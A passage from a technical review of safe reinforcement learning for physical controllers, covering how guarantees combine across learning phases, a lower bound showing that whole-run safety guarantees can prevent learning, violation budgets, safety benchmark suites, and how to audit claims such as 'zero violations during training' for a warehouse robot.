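SOOPER and SBSRL both limit the expected cost per episode, so the violations their budgets allow add up over many episodes, on top of δ. Leaving δ aside, keeping the chance of any violation in 1,000 episodes within 1% would require a budget of about 0.00001 unsafe steps per episode. SBSRL's allowance Δ would have to be even smaller, which in the example above requires a sampled model accurate to within 5 × 10⁻¹¹. SOOPER's budget limits the chance of violation less tightly, because its discounting gives little weight to violations late in an episode.

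These two methods therefore keep the same guarantee during exploration and exploitation, but it applies to averages, whereas SageDynX and the lower-confidence rule limit the probability that any violation occurs.

### Joining separate methods

An engineer can also choose a different method to suit each phase, such as Chakrabarty and colleagues' steepness estimate for the first controller, a safety filter for exploration and a certificate for the frozen policy. But according to Prajapat and colleagues, safety filters usually can't preserve the performance guarantees of the learning algorithm they protect, so a safe combination may never perform well.

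Some joining of separate guarantees is hard to avoid. SageDynX, SOOPER and SBSRL each need an externally supplied safe set, prior policy or prior model, and whoever supplies it has to show that it meets the method's assumptions.

The first check in moving from initialisation to exploration is whether both proofs cover the same constraints and disturbances. Chakrabarty and colleagues' invariant set respects actuator limits, but their model has no noise term. SageDynX requires a set that the system can't leave under any disturbance and that lies clear of all the constraints. The invariant set would therefore have to be recomputed, and might be much smaller.

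The two methods also describe the unknown function differently. For common kernels, a complexity bound B implies a limit on steepness, but the converse is false. The slope of |q| is never steeper than 1, yet no finite B holds for it under the squared exponential kernel because it has a kink at zero. An engineer with a trustworthy steepness estimate therefore still needs separate evidence for B.

At the switch from exploration to exploitation, the check concerns the state in which the new controller takes over. SageDynX's proof covers such a switch. After exploring, the system returns to the safe set and steers to the state from which the final policy should start. Noise and remaining model errors make it arrive slightly off target, so the final policy must also be safe from nearby states. For example, if the system arrives within 1 cm of the target and deviations can grow by 5% per step,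 they can reach 2.7 cm after 20 steps, and the policy must keep at least that much extra distance from every constraint.

Finally, the engineer has to add up the failure probabilities, each stated for its whole phase, and check that every bound still holds when the data determine when to switch phases. An average-cost guarantee for exploration can't serve as the premise of a hard guarantee for exploitation, because a violation may leave the system in a state that the next proof doesn't cover.

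| Requirement | Prajapat and colleagues (SageDynX) | SOOPER | SBSRL | Lower-confidence rule | Separate methods: what to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | From outside: safe set and its controller | From outside: prior policy | From outside: prior model that certifies some policy | From outside: lowest possible braking strength | The first method's output meets the second's assumptions |
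| What the guarantee limits | Any violation, at every step | Expected discounted cost per episode | Expected cost per episode | Any violation, in every run | All phases use the same constraint and the same strength |
| Total failure probability | δ | δ, plus violations within the budget | 2δ, plus violations within the budget | δ | Sum over the phases, each for its full length |
| Error bounds valid at all times | Yes, if B is valid | Yes, if B is valid | Yes, if B is valid | Yes, if the noise level is known | Bounds hold when data trigger the switch |
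| A safe option always exists | Yes: the rest of the old plan | Yes: the prior policy | Yes, at the start of each episode | Yes: a slower run | The state at handover lies where the next controller is safe |
| Performance | Final policy nearly the best reachable, over H steps | Total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Final policy nearly the best reachable | Total regret grows roughly as √(T log T) | Needs its own proof |
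| Works without resets | Yes | No | No | No | Every phase allows it |
| With neural networks | Needs an error bound they lack | Tested, but without the proof | Tested, but without the proof | Not applicable: one unknown number | Each proof survives the change of model |

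## When a guarantee for the whole run prevents learning

The braking car can learn because each cautious run measures the brakes without using up any safety margin. On some machines, a controller can learn only by using up part of the safety margin. Saligrama proves that on such a machine, a controller with a guarantee for the whole run may have to stay cautious forever, even if the machine is in perfect condition.

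### A device that only heating can test

One of his examples is a device that earns a reward equal to its command u, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. Suppose it runs for 1,000 steps and starts with 4 units of thermal headroom, the margin left before heat damages it. Each command changes the headroom d according to

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − θuₖ²

and safety requires d to stay at or above zero. The wear parameter θ is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one, and the controller doesn't know which it has. Lost headroom never comes back, and no sensor measures it. After each command the controller only receives a reading of θu plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

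If the device were known to be healthy, the controller could use the full command at every step and earn 1,000. On a worn device, the squares of all the commands may add up to at most 4. The best plan within that limit uses a command of 0.063 at every step and earns about 63. A controller that has to keep both devices safe without telling them apart can't earn more than about 63 either.

To earn more, the controller needs evidence that the device is healthy. At full command, the readings average 1 on a worn device and 0 on a healthy one. With noise of 1, a single reading provides little evidence either way, but four full commands use up all the headroom on a worn device.

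### Commitment and the information before it

Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no later actions could keep the system safe under a given alternative model. Until then, the controller has recursive feasibility under that model. For the device, commitment is the first command that raises the sum of squares above 4. This command is harmless on a healthy device but pushes the headroom below zero on a worn one.

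Information before commitment counts only the readings received before the controller chooses the committing command, because the reading that follows can't justify that choice. A complete run's log can therefore be misleading. After 100 steps at full command, the log would show that the device was healthy, but 96 of those readings would have come too late to inform the choice.

With Saligrama's usual choice, a whole-run guarantee limits the risk of a violation to 1/T², or one in a million for a run of T = 1,000 steps. Committing on a worn device always causes a violation, so the controller may still commit on such a device, but in at most one in a million runs.

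Statisticians measure this kind of evidence as the average natural logarithm of how much more likely the data are under the true model than under the alternative, in units called nats. An error rate of one in a million requires about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. On a healthy device, a command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence against wear. The squares of the commands add up to at most 4 before commitment, so the controller can collect at most 2 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. Smaller commands don't help, because halving a command reduces both the headroom it uses and the information it provides by three quarters.

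### The lower bound on regret

The controller can make two mistakes: it can fail to commit on a healthy device, or commit on a worn one. Its decision depends only on the record before commitment and perhaps on some randomness of its own. If the two devices produce similar records, the controller must therefore commit about equally often on both. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, puts a number on this:

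Pr(no commitment, if healthy) + Pr(commitment, if worn) ≥ ½ e^(−I)

where I is the most information that a safe controller can collect before commitment. The guarantee keeps the second probability below some small α, so the first must be at least ½ e^(−I) − α. Let G be the extra reward that is available only through commitment. The controller misses G whenever it doesn't commit, which gives

regret ≥ G · (½ e^(−I) − α) − ζ

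The correction ζ allows for the rare runs with a violation, and is at most 0.001 here. With G = 937, I = 2 and α equal to one in a million, any safe learner loses at least about 63 in expected reward on a healthy device. (That the cautious reward is also about 63 is a coincidence.)

This formula is simple but gives a weak bound. The theorem's exact form uses the lowest probability of not committing that is compatible with 2 nats. For the device, this probability is 82%, so the loss is at least about 769.

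A direct calculation for this device gives an even higher figure. Suppose the controller uses all its headroom for readings and applies the best statistical test. The average results for healthy and worn devices are two standard deviations apart. To pass at most one worn device in a million, the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations from the worn average. This is 2.75 beyond the healthy average, so only 0.3% of healthy devices pass. No other schedule of commands does better, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the sum of squares. On a healthy device, a safe learner therefore earns at most about 66 on average and loses about 934.

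### Why waiting doesn't help

A longer run doesn't give the controller more headroom, so the evidence available to it stays at 2 nats. If the permitted risk over a run of T steps is 1/T², the evidence it needs grows as 2 ln T.

| Steps | Evidence needed (nats) | Evidence available (nats) | Cautious reward | Reward if known to be healthy | Healthy devices that pass the best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
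| 1,000 | 13.8 | 2 | 63 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 2 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 2 | 632 | 100,000 | 0.0006% |

The average loss grows in proportion to T even if the engineer allows a 1% risk for the whole run, whatever its length, so the falling risk limit is not the main cause. With a 1% limit, 37% of healthy devices pass the best test, and the other 63% stay at low power for as long as they run.

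The loss also depends on which levels of wear are plausible. Slight wear uses little headroom, but it is hard to detect. If θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the minimum loss rises from 63 to about 330. The simple formula gives this highest bound for a healthy device paired with one whose θ is about 0.07. As the run gets longer, the bound approaches half the full reward.

The loss is smaller if even the better device wears a little. With θ = 0.25 instead of 0, a fully informed controller earns only 126, because it also has to ration its headroom. The simple formula then gives a minimum loss of about 10. Both the possible gain and the loss grow only with √T, so the loss per step shrinks over time, but the controller still loses a fixed share of the possible gain however long it runs.

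### Linear regulation with an unknown constraint direction

Saligrama finds the same obstacle in linear regulation, a standard control problem in which the controller holds a state near zero while minimising a cost function. In one version, a disturbance pushes the state up or down by w at each step, and either of two actuators can cancel it. One actuator reduces a hidden margin d₀ by the square of its input at each step. The controller doesn't know which actuator this is, so it doesn't know the direction of the safety constraint in the space of inputs. A noisy sensor measures only that actuator's input.

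A controller that knew the answer could use the harmless actuator and keep the state at zero. Without that knowledge, it has to ration both actuators, so over a long run it can cancel almost none of the disturbance. Exact measurements of the state don't help, because both actuators move it in the same way. The controller can collect at most about 2d₀/σ² nats before commitment, where σ is the sensor noise. In the long run, its regret per step is at least

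½ w² · ( 1/(1 + ρ)² − λ ) · e^(−2d₀/σ²)

where ρ is the fraction of the state that carries over to the next step and λ is the price of control effort. This is positive if λ is less than 1/(1 + ρ)². For w = 1, ρ = 0.5, λ = 0.1, d₀ = 1 and σ = 1, it is 0.023 per step, while the informed controller's total cost is at most 0.1 per step.

In another version, the engineer knows which actuator uses the margin but suspects the other one also uses a little of it. A possible side effect of size 1/√T, which is 1% when T is 10,000 steps, is enough to block almost all the benefit of learning as T grows.

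### Constraints that leave safe operation informative

Other constrained regulation problems allow safe learning. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, prove that regret over T steps can grow roughly as √T, whereas earlier methods for several state variables achieved T^(2/3). For 10,000 steps, these rates give 100 and 464, ignoring constants. Their algorithm picks the best policy under a favourable plausible model, then moves it towards a known safe policy until it is verifiably safe. They assume that random disturbances affect the system in every direction, and that the known policy is stable and satisfies the constraints by a margin. The system therefore keeps producing data, and no experiment permanently uses up a margin. They limit the probability of violating each constraint at each step separately, which is weaker than a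 guarantee for the whole run.

A constraint can even speed up learning. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) study a system with one state variable, xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + b uₖ + wₖ, where a and b are unknown. Under a linear controller u = −Kx, the action is always the same multiple of the state, so the data determine a − bK but not a and b separately. Near the edge of the safe region, a safe controller has to depart from this fixed ratio, which helps to distinguish a from b. They prove that learning is faster than in the unconstrained problem whenever the constraint affects the optimal controller.

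The braking car is also a favourable case. If its true braking strength is 6.25 m/s², one run at 20 m/s provides about 2.5 nats of evidence against the worst case of 4 m/s². That is more than the thermal device can ever collect, and six such runs provide more than 13.8 nats.

### Scope of the bound

The bound limits performance under a guarantee. Safe control is still possible, since the cautious controller keeps the thermal device safe for all 1,000 steps and earns 63. The limit doesn't come from the learning algorithm, because even a better estimator can't extract evidence that the safe readings don't contain.

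A guarantee for the whole run can prevent learning when it has to hold under every plausible model. A guarantee that averages over models, like the one by Lew and colleagues, can permit much more. For example, if 1% of devices are worn and the permitted average risk is 1%, the controller may run every device at full command and overheat all the worn ones.

An engineer can check for this obstacle before building anything. For linear systems with Gaussian sensor noise, no random disturbances and a single quadratic margin, Saligrama gives an exact formula for the information available before commitment. It equals the margin times the largest ratio of information gained to margin used that any sequence of commands can achieve. If some informative command uses no margin, the information is unlimited. With several constraints, a semidefinite program gives an upper limit on the information.

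A low ceiling means some loss is unavoidable. Learning can still fail under a high ceiling, because different alternatives may require different experiments, or the controller may have no safe route from the experiment to the better way of operating. Saligrama leaves open the general case in which information grows without limit but more slowly than the length of the run.

### A direct sensor or a renewable margin

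A sensor that measures headroom would remove the obstacle. After one full command, a worn device has 3 units left and a healthy one has 4. This difference remains while the device idles, so with noise of 1, the reading at each further step adds half a nat. Reaching the required 13.8 nats takes about 28 of the 1,000 steps. The original sensor can't do this because it measures only the effect of the current command, so its readings at zero command are only noise.

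The guarantee then depends on the new sensor's calibration. If the sensor reads one unit too high, a worn device looks exactly like a healthy one, and averaging more readings doesn't remove the error.

The designer can also make the experiment repeatable. Suppose cooling restores 0.1 units of headroom per step. The controller can then keep testing at a rate that even a worn device can sustain, and it collects 13.8 nats in about 236 steps. On a healthy device, it can use the full command for the remaining 764 steps. This takes time and requires a margin that can recover, so it wouldn't work for damage such as metal fatigue, which cooling doesn't reverse.

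### Data from outside the run

Collecting evidence before switch-on doesn't use up the machine's margin. The thermal device needs about 11.8 more nats of evidence, which 24 readings at full command would supply. An engineer could take them on a test bench if it had enough extra cooling to prevent damage. The guarantee would then also depend on the bench, because if the cooling changes the sensor's response, the controller may start by wrongly treating the device as healthy. Records from other devices of the same type wouldn't establish whether this one is healthy, because wear differs from one device to the next.

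Outside data also limit where later exploration can go. *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, a 2026 paper on exploration after offline training, notes that safe methods stay close enough to the region covered by the initial policy's data to be able to recover. It proposes training a policy entirely on recorded data, then running it unchanged to collect new data near the region's boundary. This avoids unpredictable updates on the running machine, but the policy can't learn from what it finds until the next round of training.

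*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that when mistakes can be irreparable, no meaningful regret guarantee is possible without an additional assumption, such as a known constraint or a safe fallback action. Wendl and colleagues use a prior policy as such a fallback, and it earns less reward whenever it takes over.

### A budget for violations

If small violations are tolerable, an engineer can limit their total instead of the probability that any occurs. Saligrama notes that his theorem may not apply to such a limit, because it may allow the controller to commit often under the dangerous model.

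Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, show the benefit of this in a simpler problem. In each round, the learner chooses an action, and the reward and constraint values are unknown linear functions of that action. Their algorithm, DOSS, allows any action that is safe under at least one plausible model, whereas a cautious learner requires safety under all of them. Over T rounds, the total reward lost grows only as the square of log T, while the total size of the violations grows roughly as √T. The average violation per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total has no fixed limit.

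They also prove that no algorithm can always keep both totals logarithmic. Suppose the learner wants the largest x for which ax ≤ 0.25, and a is either 0.45 or 0.55. The best safe choice is 0.56 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. With noise of 1, the learner needs on the order of 100 rounds to tell the cases apart. Until then, it risks violating the limit if it chooses x near 0.56 and losing reward if it chooses x near 0.45.

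In this kind of problem, a learner that knows a safe action can avoid all violations. According to Gangrade and colleagues, existing methods of this type have regret bounds proportional to √T/M, where M is the known action's safety margin, so halving the margin doubles the bound. Gangrade and Saligrama's *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* achieves zero violations and regret of order √T with less computation. This is consistent with the result for the thermal device, because actions in these problems don't reduce the margin available in later rounds.

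*VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) applies a budget to an industrial cooling system. Its algorithm tunes a valve and two fan speeds to save power, while the refrigerant leaving the compressor should stay below 331 K. Each test uses an amount of the budget equal to the square of the excess temperature, so a budget of 10 allows ten tests in which the refrigerant is 1 K too hot, or one in which it is about 3 K too hot. The algorithm runs a test only if there is a high probability that it will use no more than a chosen share of the remaining budget. If these probabilities are correct, the total stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

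In a detailed simulation, the method with a budget of 10 cut power use by about 9% after 20 steps, compared with the best initial safe setting. It also found good settings much faster than a safe Bayesian optimiser. Raising the budget to 20 brought little further benefit. A standard constrained optimiser without a budget exceeded 10 by more than a factor of ten.

Other methods limit the number of violations rather than their size, a case that *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also covers. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, test a set of actions and discard those that appear unsafe. Their rule finds all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of rounds, and the number of unsafe actions taken stays constant over time. However, it may discard some safe actions, and this is more likely the faster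 it discards. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the approach to systems with changing states.

A budget for violations only makes sense if the machine survives them. To collect 13.8 nats of information with its original sensor, the thermal device needs about 28 units of headroom. A worn device has only 4, so it would have to exceed its limit by almost 24 units. If that destroys the device, the engineer can't use the information to control it.

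### Cautious performance and certified candidate lists

The remaining option is to accept the cautious reward, which for the thermal device is 63 instead of 1,000. This may be reasonable if a replacement is expensive enough. When there are more than two plausible models, the controller can sometimes earn more by ruling out some of them and staying safe under the rest, which Saligrama calls a certified candidate list.

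His example has eight components, one of which is drifting towards its limit. The controller can operate normally for 36 steps before it has to act. At each step it inspects one component, and the reading averages 2.5 times the noise level if that component is faulty and zero if it is sound. The controller rules out a component once its readings are a million times more likely if it is sound than if it is faulty. The probability that this rule ever excludes the faulty component is at most one in a million.

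After the 36 steps, the controller divides its countermeasures among the components still on the list. It can run at a quarter of full output with four candidates and at full output with one. Shorter lists require more evidence. Cutting eight candidates to four takes at least about 0.7 nats, and identifying the faulty component takes about 2.1.

In 100,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the final list contained 3.6 components on average. It had shrunk to one component in 10.6% of runs and only partly in 88.9%. The average reward per step was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a controller that kept all eight candidates and 1 for one that knew the faulty component from the start. Narrowing the list thus closed 28% of the gap between those two controllers without weakening the guarantee.

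## Testing a claim of safety

A proof of safety applies to a machine only if the machine meets the proof's assumptions, and many learning controllers have only test results. Someone deciding whether to approve a learning controller can work through six steps in order.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the phases that the claim covers | A phase without any claim | That the other phases are safe |
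| 2. List the assumptions | What the claim depends on | Whether the assumptions are true |
| 3. Test each assumption on data the method did not use | That an assumption is false | That it holds in untested conditions |
| 4. Count violations in each phase | An upper limit on the violation rate in the test conditions | That the rate is zero |
| 5. Test the switches between phases | A handover that fails | That every possible handover works |
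| 6. Stress the system outside its assumptions | How much room there is before a violation | How likely such conditions are |

### Phases and assumptions

The assessor first writes down which controller ran the machine in each period, from the first data collection to the final policy, and which of these periods the claim covers. The word "safe" doesn't specify the periods, because García and Fernández's definition applies to "learning and/or deployment". *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) keeps that phrase and adds two requirements that are also worth checking, that the reward matches the real objective and that a person can intervene.

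To list the assumptions, the assessor can use Schoellig and colleagues' table of the prior knowledge that each family of methods needs. A Gaussian process, for example, needs a prior mean, a kernel and a noise model. Bayesian linear regression, which fits the weights of formulas chosen in advance, gives overconfident predictions if the formulas are wrong. The assessor should write each assumption as a number with a source, such as "braking strength of at least 4 m/s², from the supplier's tests".

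Some assumptions are so common that they are easy to miss. Brunke and colleagues assume throughout their survey that the controller can measure the state directly, with some noise. A robot that estimates its position from camera images needs a separate check of that estimate.

To test an assumption, the assessor needs data that nobody used to fit the model or choose its settings. Holding back entire runs is best, because two measurements taken a hundredth of a second apart are nearly the same. The acceptable number of misses depends on the type of error band. A 99% band for each point separately allows about one miss in 100. If the band should contain the whole function at all times with 99% probability, as in Prajapat and colleagues' method, a single confirmed miss is strong evidence against the assumptions. The assessor can confirm a miss by repeating the measurement until the noise averages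 out.

### Counting violations by phase

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts a test episode as violating if it incurs any penalty for breaking a constraint. This strict rule suits a safety claim but ignores severity, so the assessor should also record how far and for how long the system went beyond its limits.

A test should count violations separately for each phase, including any that occurred during pretraining, warm-up periods, abandoned runs and the runs in which developers tuned the algorithm's settings. If an operator stopped the machine, the episode should count as a violation unless the records show that the machine would have stayed safe.

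The count for exploration has to come from the actions the controller took while learning, not from separate evaluation episodes like those of Narava and colleagues. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) had already recommended measures that cover all of the learner's experience during training.

### What the benchmark suites measure

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Its best-known successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) offers eight families of tasks that run on graphics processors. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), which comes from control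 research, provides a cart-pole and two simplified drones.

| Suite | Violations during training | Violations of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Average cost per step over all of training | Average cost per episode |
| Safety-Gymnasium | A chart of how often episodes fall into bands such as "Strongly Unsafe" | Average cost per episode, relative to a limit of 25 |
| CRAX | Average excess over a limit of 25 per episode, for four methods at the easiest level | Average cost over 128 episodes, with a limit of 25 |
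| safe-control-gym | Constraint values at every step, for the user to count | The same |

Oh and colleagues say Safety-Gymnasium is meant to test whether agents can learn without sacrificing safety during training. But its main tables report the final policies, so they give little information about exploration.

A policy that passes these benchmarks may still violate constraints regularly. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a policy with 24 unsafe steps in every episode is within the limit of 25. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of industrial planning problems, uses the same threshold. It counts a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if the violation is below 25 and the reward is within 35% of the best possible.

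The training measures also differ. If every 1,000-step training episode has 24 unsafe steps, CRAX's measure is zero because the cost never exceeds the limit, while Safety Gym's cost rate is 2.4%. Ray, Achiam and Amodei acknowledge that the cost rate also has a weakness, because averaging over a very long run can obscure violations from its early stages.

None of these measures counts pretraining separately. In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy without constraints for half of the training steps, then used it to initialise constrained algorithms. They report only the final results. The pretraining probably contained many violations, because in their main comparison the unconstrained algorithm finished with an average cost of 106 per episode on one of the tasks used in this experiment, over four times the limit.

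Benchmark results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of one algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, on a task where a humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit. The final policies had average safety costs of 238%, 79% and 1% of the permitted amount. The safest one earned 5% of the reward of an unconstrained algorithm, while the other two earned about 70%. An assessor therefore has to test the code that will run on the machine.

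### A ranking that depends on the phase

In the CRAX comparison, P3O produced the best final policies. It raises a penalty on cost for as long as the policy exceeds its limit. Across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, it earned the highest reward among policies within the limit in 8 of 24 cases, more than any other method. But Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training at the easiest level, and there P3O exceeded the limit by the most on nearly every task where any method exceeded it.

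The difference is clearest in the humanoid speed task. P3O's final policy had an average cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but over the whole of training P3O exceeded that limit by an average of more than 25 per episode.

On this task, the ranking of two other methods depended on whether cost was measured during training or after it. PPO-Lagrangian uses the adjustable penalty on cost described earlier, and PPO-PID adjusts that penalty in a way that damps overshoot. PPO-Lagrangian's final policy had the lower cost, 12.0 against 14.3, but PPO-PID exceeded the limit less during training. Both final policies passed, and the difference in their costs is small enough that it may be chance. A fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit in training, but it barely learned to walk and earned less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, so a low count of violations can simply mean that the controller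 never attempted the task.

Tomilin and colleagues say in one appendix that their training curves show costs measured in evaluation, and in another that the curves show costs from the training runs themselves. An assessor would need to know which is correct, because an evaluation may leave out the random actions that make exploration dangerous.

### Why zero observed violations is weak evidence

Suppose a fixed controller violates a constraint in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

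p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a controller that fails in 1% of its runs would still pass such a test about 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

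Tests alone therefore can't support the very small failure probabilities in some of the proofs, such as the one in a million for the thermal device. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so if the braking car made all 300 runs on a dry road, the bound doesn't apply to a wet one.

The assessor should fix the number of runs in advance and ask about earlier attempts. If the true rate is 1% and a developer repeats the 300-run test ten times, the chance that at least one test has no violations is about 40%. The test can continue after a single violation, but the violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 470 runs to support a rate below 1%.

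### The whole learning run as the unit of testing

The 3/n bound requires independent runs of the same controller. Episodes within a learning run are not independent, because each policy depends on data from earlier episodes. They also do not use the same controller, because the policy keeps changing.

Suppose a controller completes 10,000 training episodes without a violation, all in one learning run. If the assessor treats the episodes as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.03% per episode. But one learning run in five might start with a poor model and crash, and a single clean run would not reveal this. If the assessor counts runs instead of episodes, the sample size is one, and the exact upper bound on the probability of a violation in a run is 95%.

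Each test must therefore cover an entire learning run, from switch-on to the final policy, including any pretraining that the developer would repeat for a new machine. A run is clean only if it contains no violations. To support a claim that fewer than 5% of learning runs contain a violation, the assessor needs 59 clean runs. Explorations that start from the same pretrained policy, as in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' tests, don't count as separate runs of the whole procedure.

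Once the policy is frozen, ordinary episodes with random starting states are independent again. Then 300 episodes without a violation support the claim that the violation rate is below 1%, but only for that policy, not for the next one the same procedure produces.

Published comparisons rarely include enough learning runs to test a claim of safety. Tomilin and colleagues used ten per method, which they chose by measuring the uncertainty in average reward and cost for different numbers of runs. The typical uncertainty was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the estimate looked more certain after three runs than after 20. Ten runs may be enough to compare averages, but even if none of them has a violation, violations could still occur in a quarter of all learning runs.

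Larger numbers of runs are practical in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues completed one 500-million-step run on a robot-arm task in 13 minutes, so 300 runs would take 65 hours on the same graphics processor. A real arm making 50 decisions per second, the rate in the simulated task, would need 116 days for a single run. On hardware, this kind of test is realistic only for methods that learn from little data. If each learning run takes ten minutes, 300 runs take 50 hours, plus the time for resets.

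### Forcing the switches

The assessor has to force each switch to happen at a bad moment, because normal operation may rarely trigger one then. The switches include the handover from the first controller to the exploring policy, every intervention by a filter or backup, each model update, and the change to the final policy. Good test cases are switches at the highest permitted speed, at the edge of the safe set, and when the computer is busiest.

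Suppose the braking car enters at 24 m/s with brakes that deliver 6.25 m/s². It needs 46.1 m to stop, which leaves 3.9 m before the wall. If the backup controller takes over 0.1 seconds late, the car travels an extra 2.4 m and still stops in time. If it takes over 0.2 seconds late, the car travels an extra 4.8 m and hits the wall. Both controllers may have passed their own tests, because the delay occurs only in the handover between them.

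Learning can also fail to correct a bad starting policy. When Tomilin and colleagues started four constrained algorithms from the unconstrained policy on the robot-arm task, only FOCOPS ended within the cost limit.

The assessor chooses the worst states, so these tests are not a random sample and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them. A failure still reveals a defect, but the failure rate can't be estimated from a series of successes.

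### Stressing the system outside its assumptions

For this step, safe-control-gym lets the user vary the robot's mass and starting state, or push it with an external force such as wind. The user can also add noise, a constant offset or a short pulse to the actions or measurements, and repeat exactly the same disturbance with another controller.

The assessor increases one disturbance until the first violation, then compares the disturbance at that point with the limit assumed in the proof. Suppose the proof allows a payload of up to 2 kg. A violation at 1.8 kg means that the proof, the code or another assumption is wrong. A first violation at 2.1 kg or at 4 kg is consistent with the guarantee, but if violations begin at 2.1 kg, a small weighing error is enough to cause an accident. The assessor should then combine disturbances, because a controller that handles a heavy load and a biased sensor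 separately may fail when both are present.

### Simulation and hardware as evidence

In simulation, a tester can run the controller many times, know the system's state exactly and observe safety violations that harm nobody. However, if the developer designed the controller using the same simulator or the same equations, the test repeats any mistakes in them, and more runs don't reveal those mistakes.

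Tomilin and colleagues show how much results can depend on the simulation. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched versions of a four-legged walking task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. The final rewards and costs were similar, but in CRAX the robot reached its best performance after about 1.0 million steps instead of 1.9 million, and exceeded the cost limit less on the way. The two versions calculate ground contact differently and use different implementations of the algorithm. In this case, the results for the final policy agreed more closely between the two versions than the results for training did.

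Hardware trials include the friction, delays and sensor faults that a simulator may leave out. But they are supervised, usually few, and often run on one machine. Twenty hardware runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%, and they don't cover differences between machines. Ji and colleagues caution that their simulated results may transfer poorly to complex real applications.

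Hardware measurements work best for testing the assumptions, such as the size of the model's errors, and simulation works best for the large number of learning runs that follow. A rate from simulation still depends on how well the simulator matched the hardware measurements.

### An audit of "zero violations during training"

Suppose a company claims that its warehouse robot learned to drive with "zero violations during training" in 1,000 episodes. The robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from the shelves. The assessor asks for all the records and finds the following.

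| Phase | Records | Part of the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining in simulation | 1,200 violations | No |
| Warm-up on the real robot | 2 violations in 50 episodes | No |
| Exploration on the real robot | 0 violations in 1,000 completed episodes, and 7 more that an operator stopped | Only the completed episodes |
| Final policy, without random actions | 1 violation in 100 episodes | No |

The claim covers only the exploration phase. The simulated violations harmed nobody, but the two during warm-up happened on the real robot, so the company can't claim a safe initialisation. The final policy's single violation is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 5%.

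**Assumptions.** The safety filter assumes that the robot's position estimates are accurate to within 5 cm. The assessor compares them with an external tracker and finds errors of up to 9 cm near the loading door. The company used the same estimates to count violations, so the closest approach in its log, 0.53 m, may have been as little as 0.44 m.

The 1,000 episodes come from five learning runs, so they cannot be treated as independent. Assuming independence would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of a violation per episode. The operator's seven interventions fall in two of the runs, but even five runs with no violations or interventions would leave an upper bound of 45% per run. All five runs also started from the same pretrained policy, so the complete procedure, including pretraining, was carried out only once.

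**Switches.** The filter normally responds within 0.05 seconds, but takes 0.25 seconds while the computer updates the model. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m in the extra 0.2 seconds, but the filter allows only 0.1 m for delays.

In the stress test, the first violation caused by overloading occurs at 20% above the rated load. This doesn't contradict the claim, but the warehouse's operators need to know about it.

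The records show only that one robot, starting from one pretrained policy and with an operator ready to intervene, recorded no violations in its own log during 1,000 completed exploration episodes. Before repeating the trial, the company has to correct the position error and the filter's delay. To support a claim that fewer than 5% of learning runs contain a violation, it then needs 59 such runs without one, each with its own pretraining and with violations counted by an independent position sensor.
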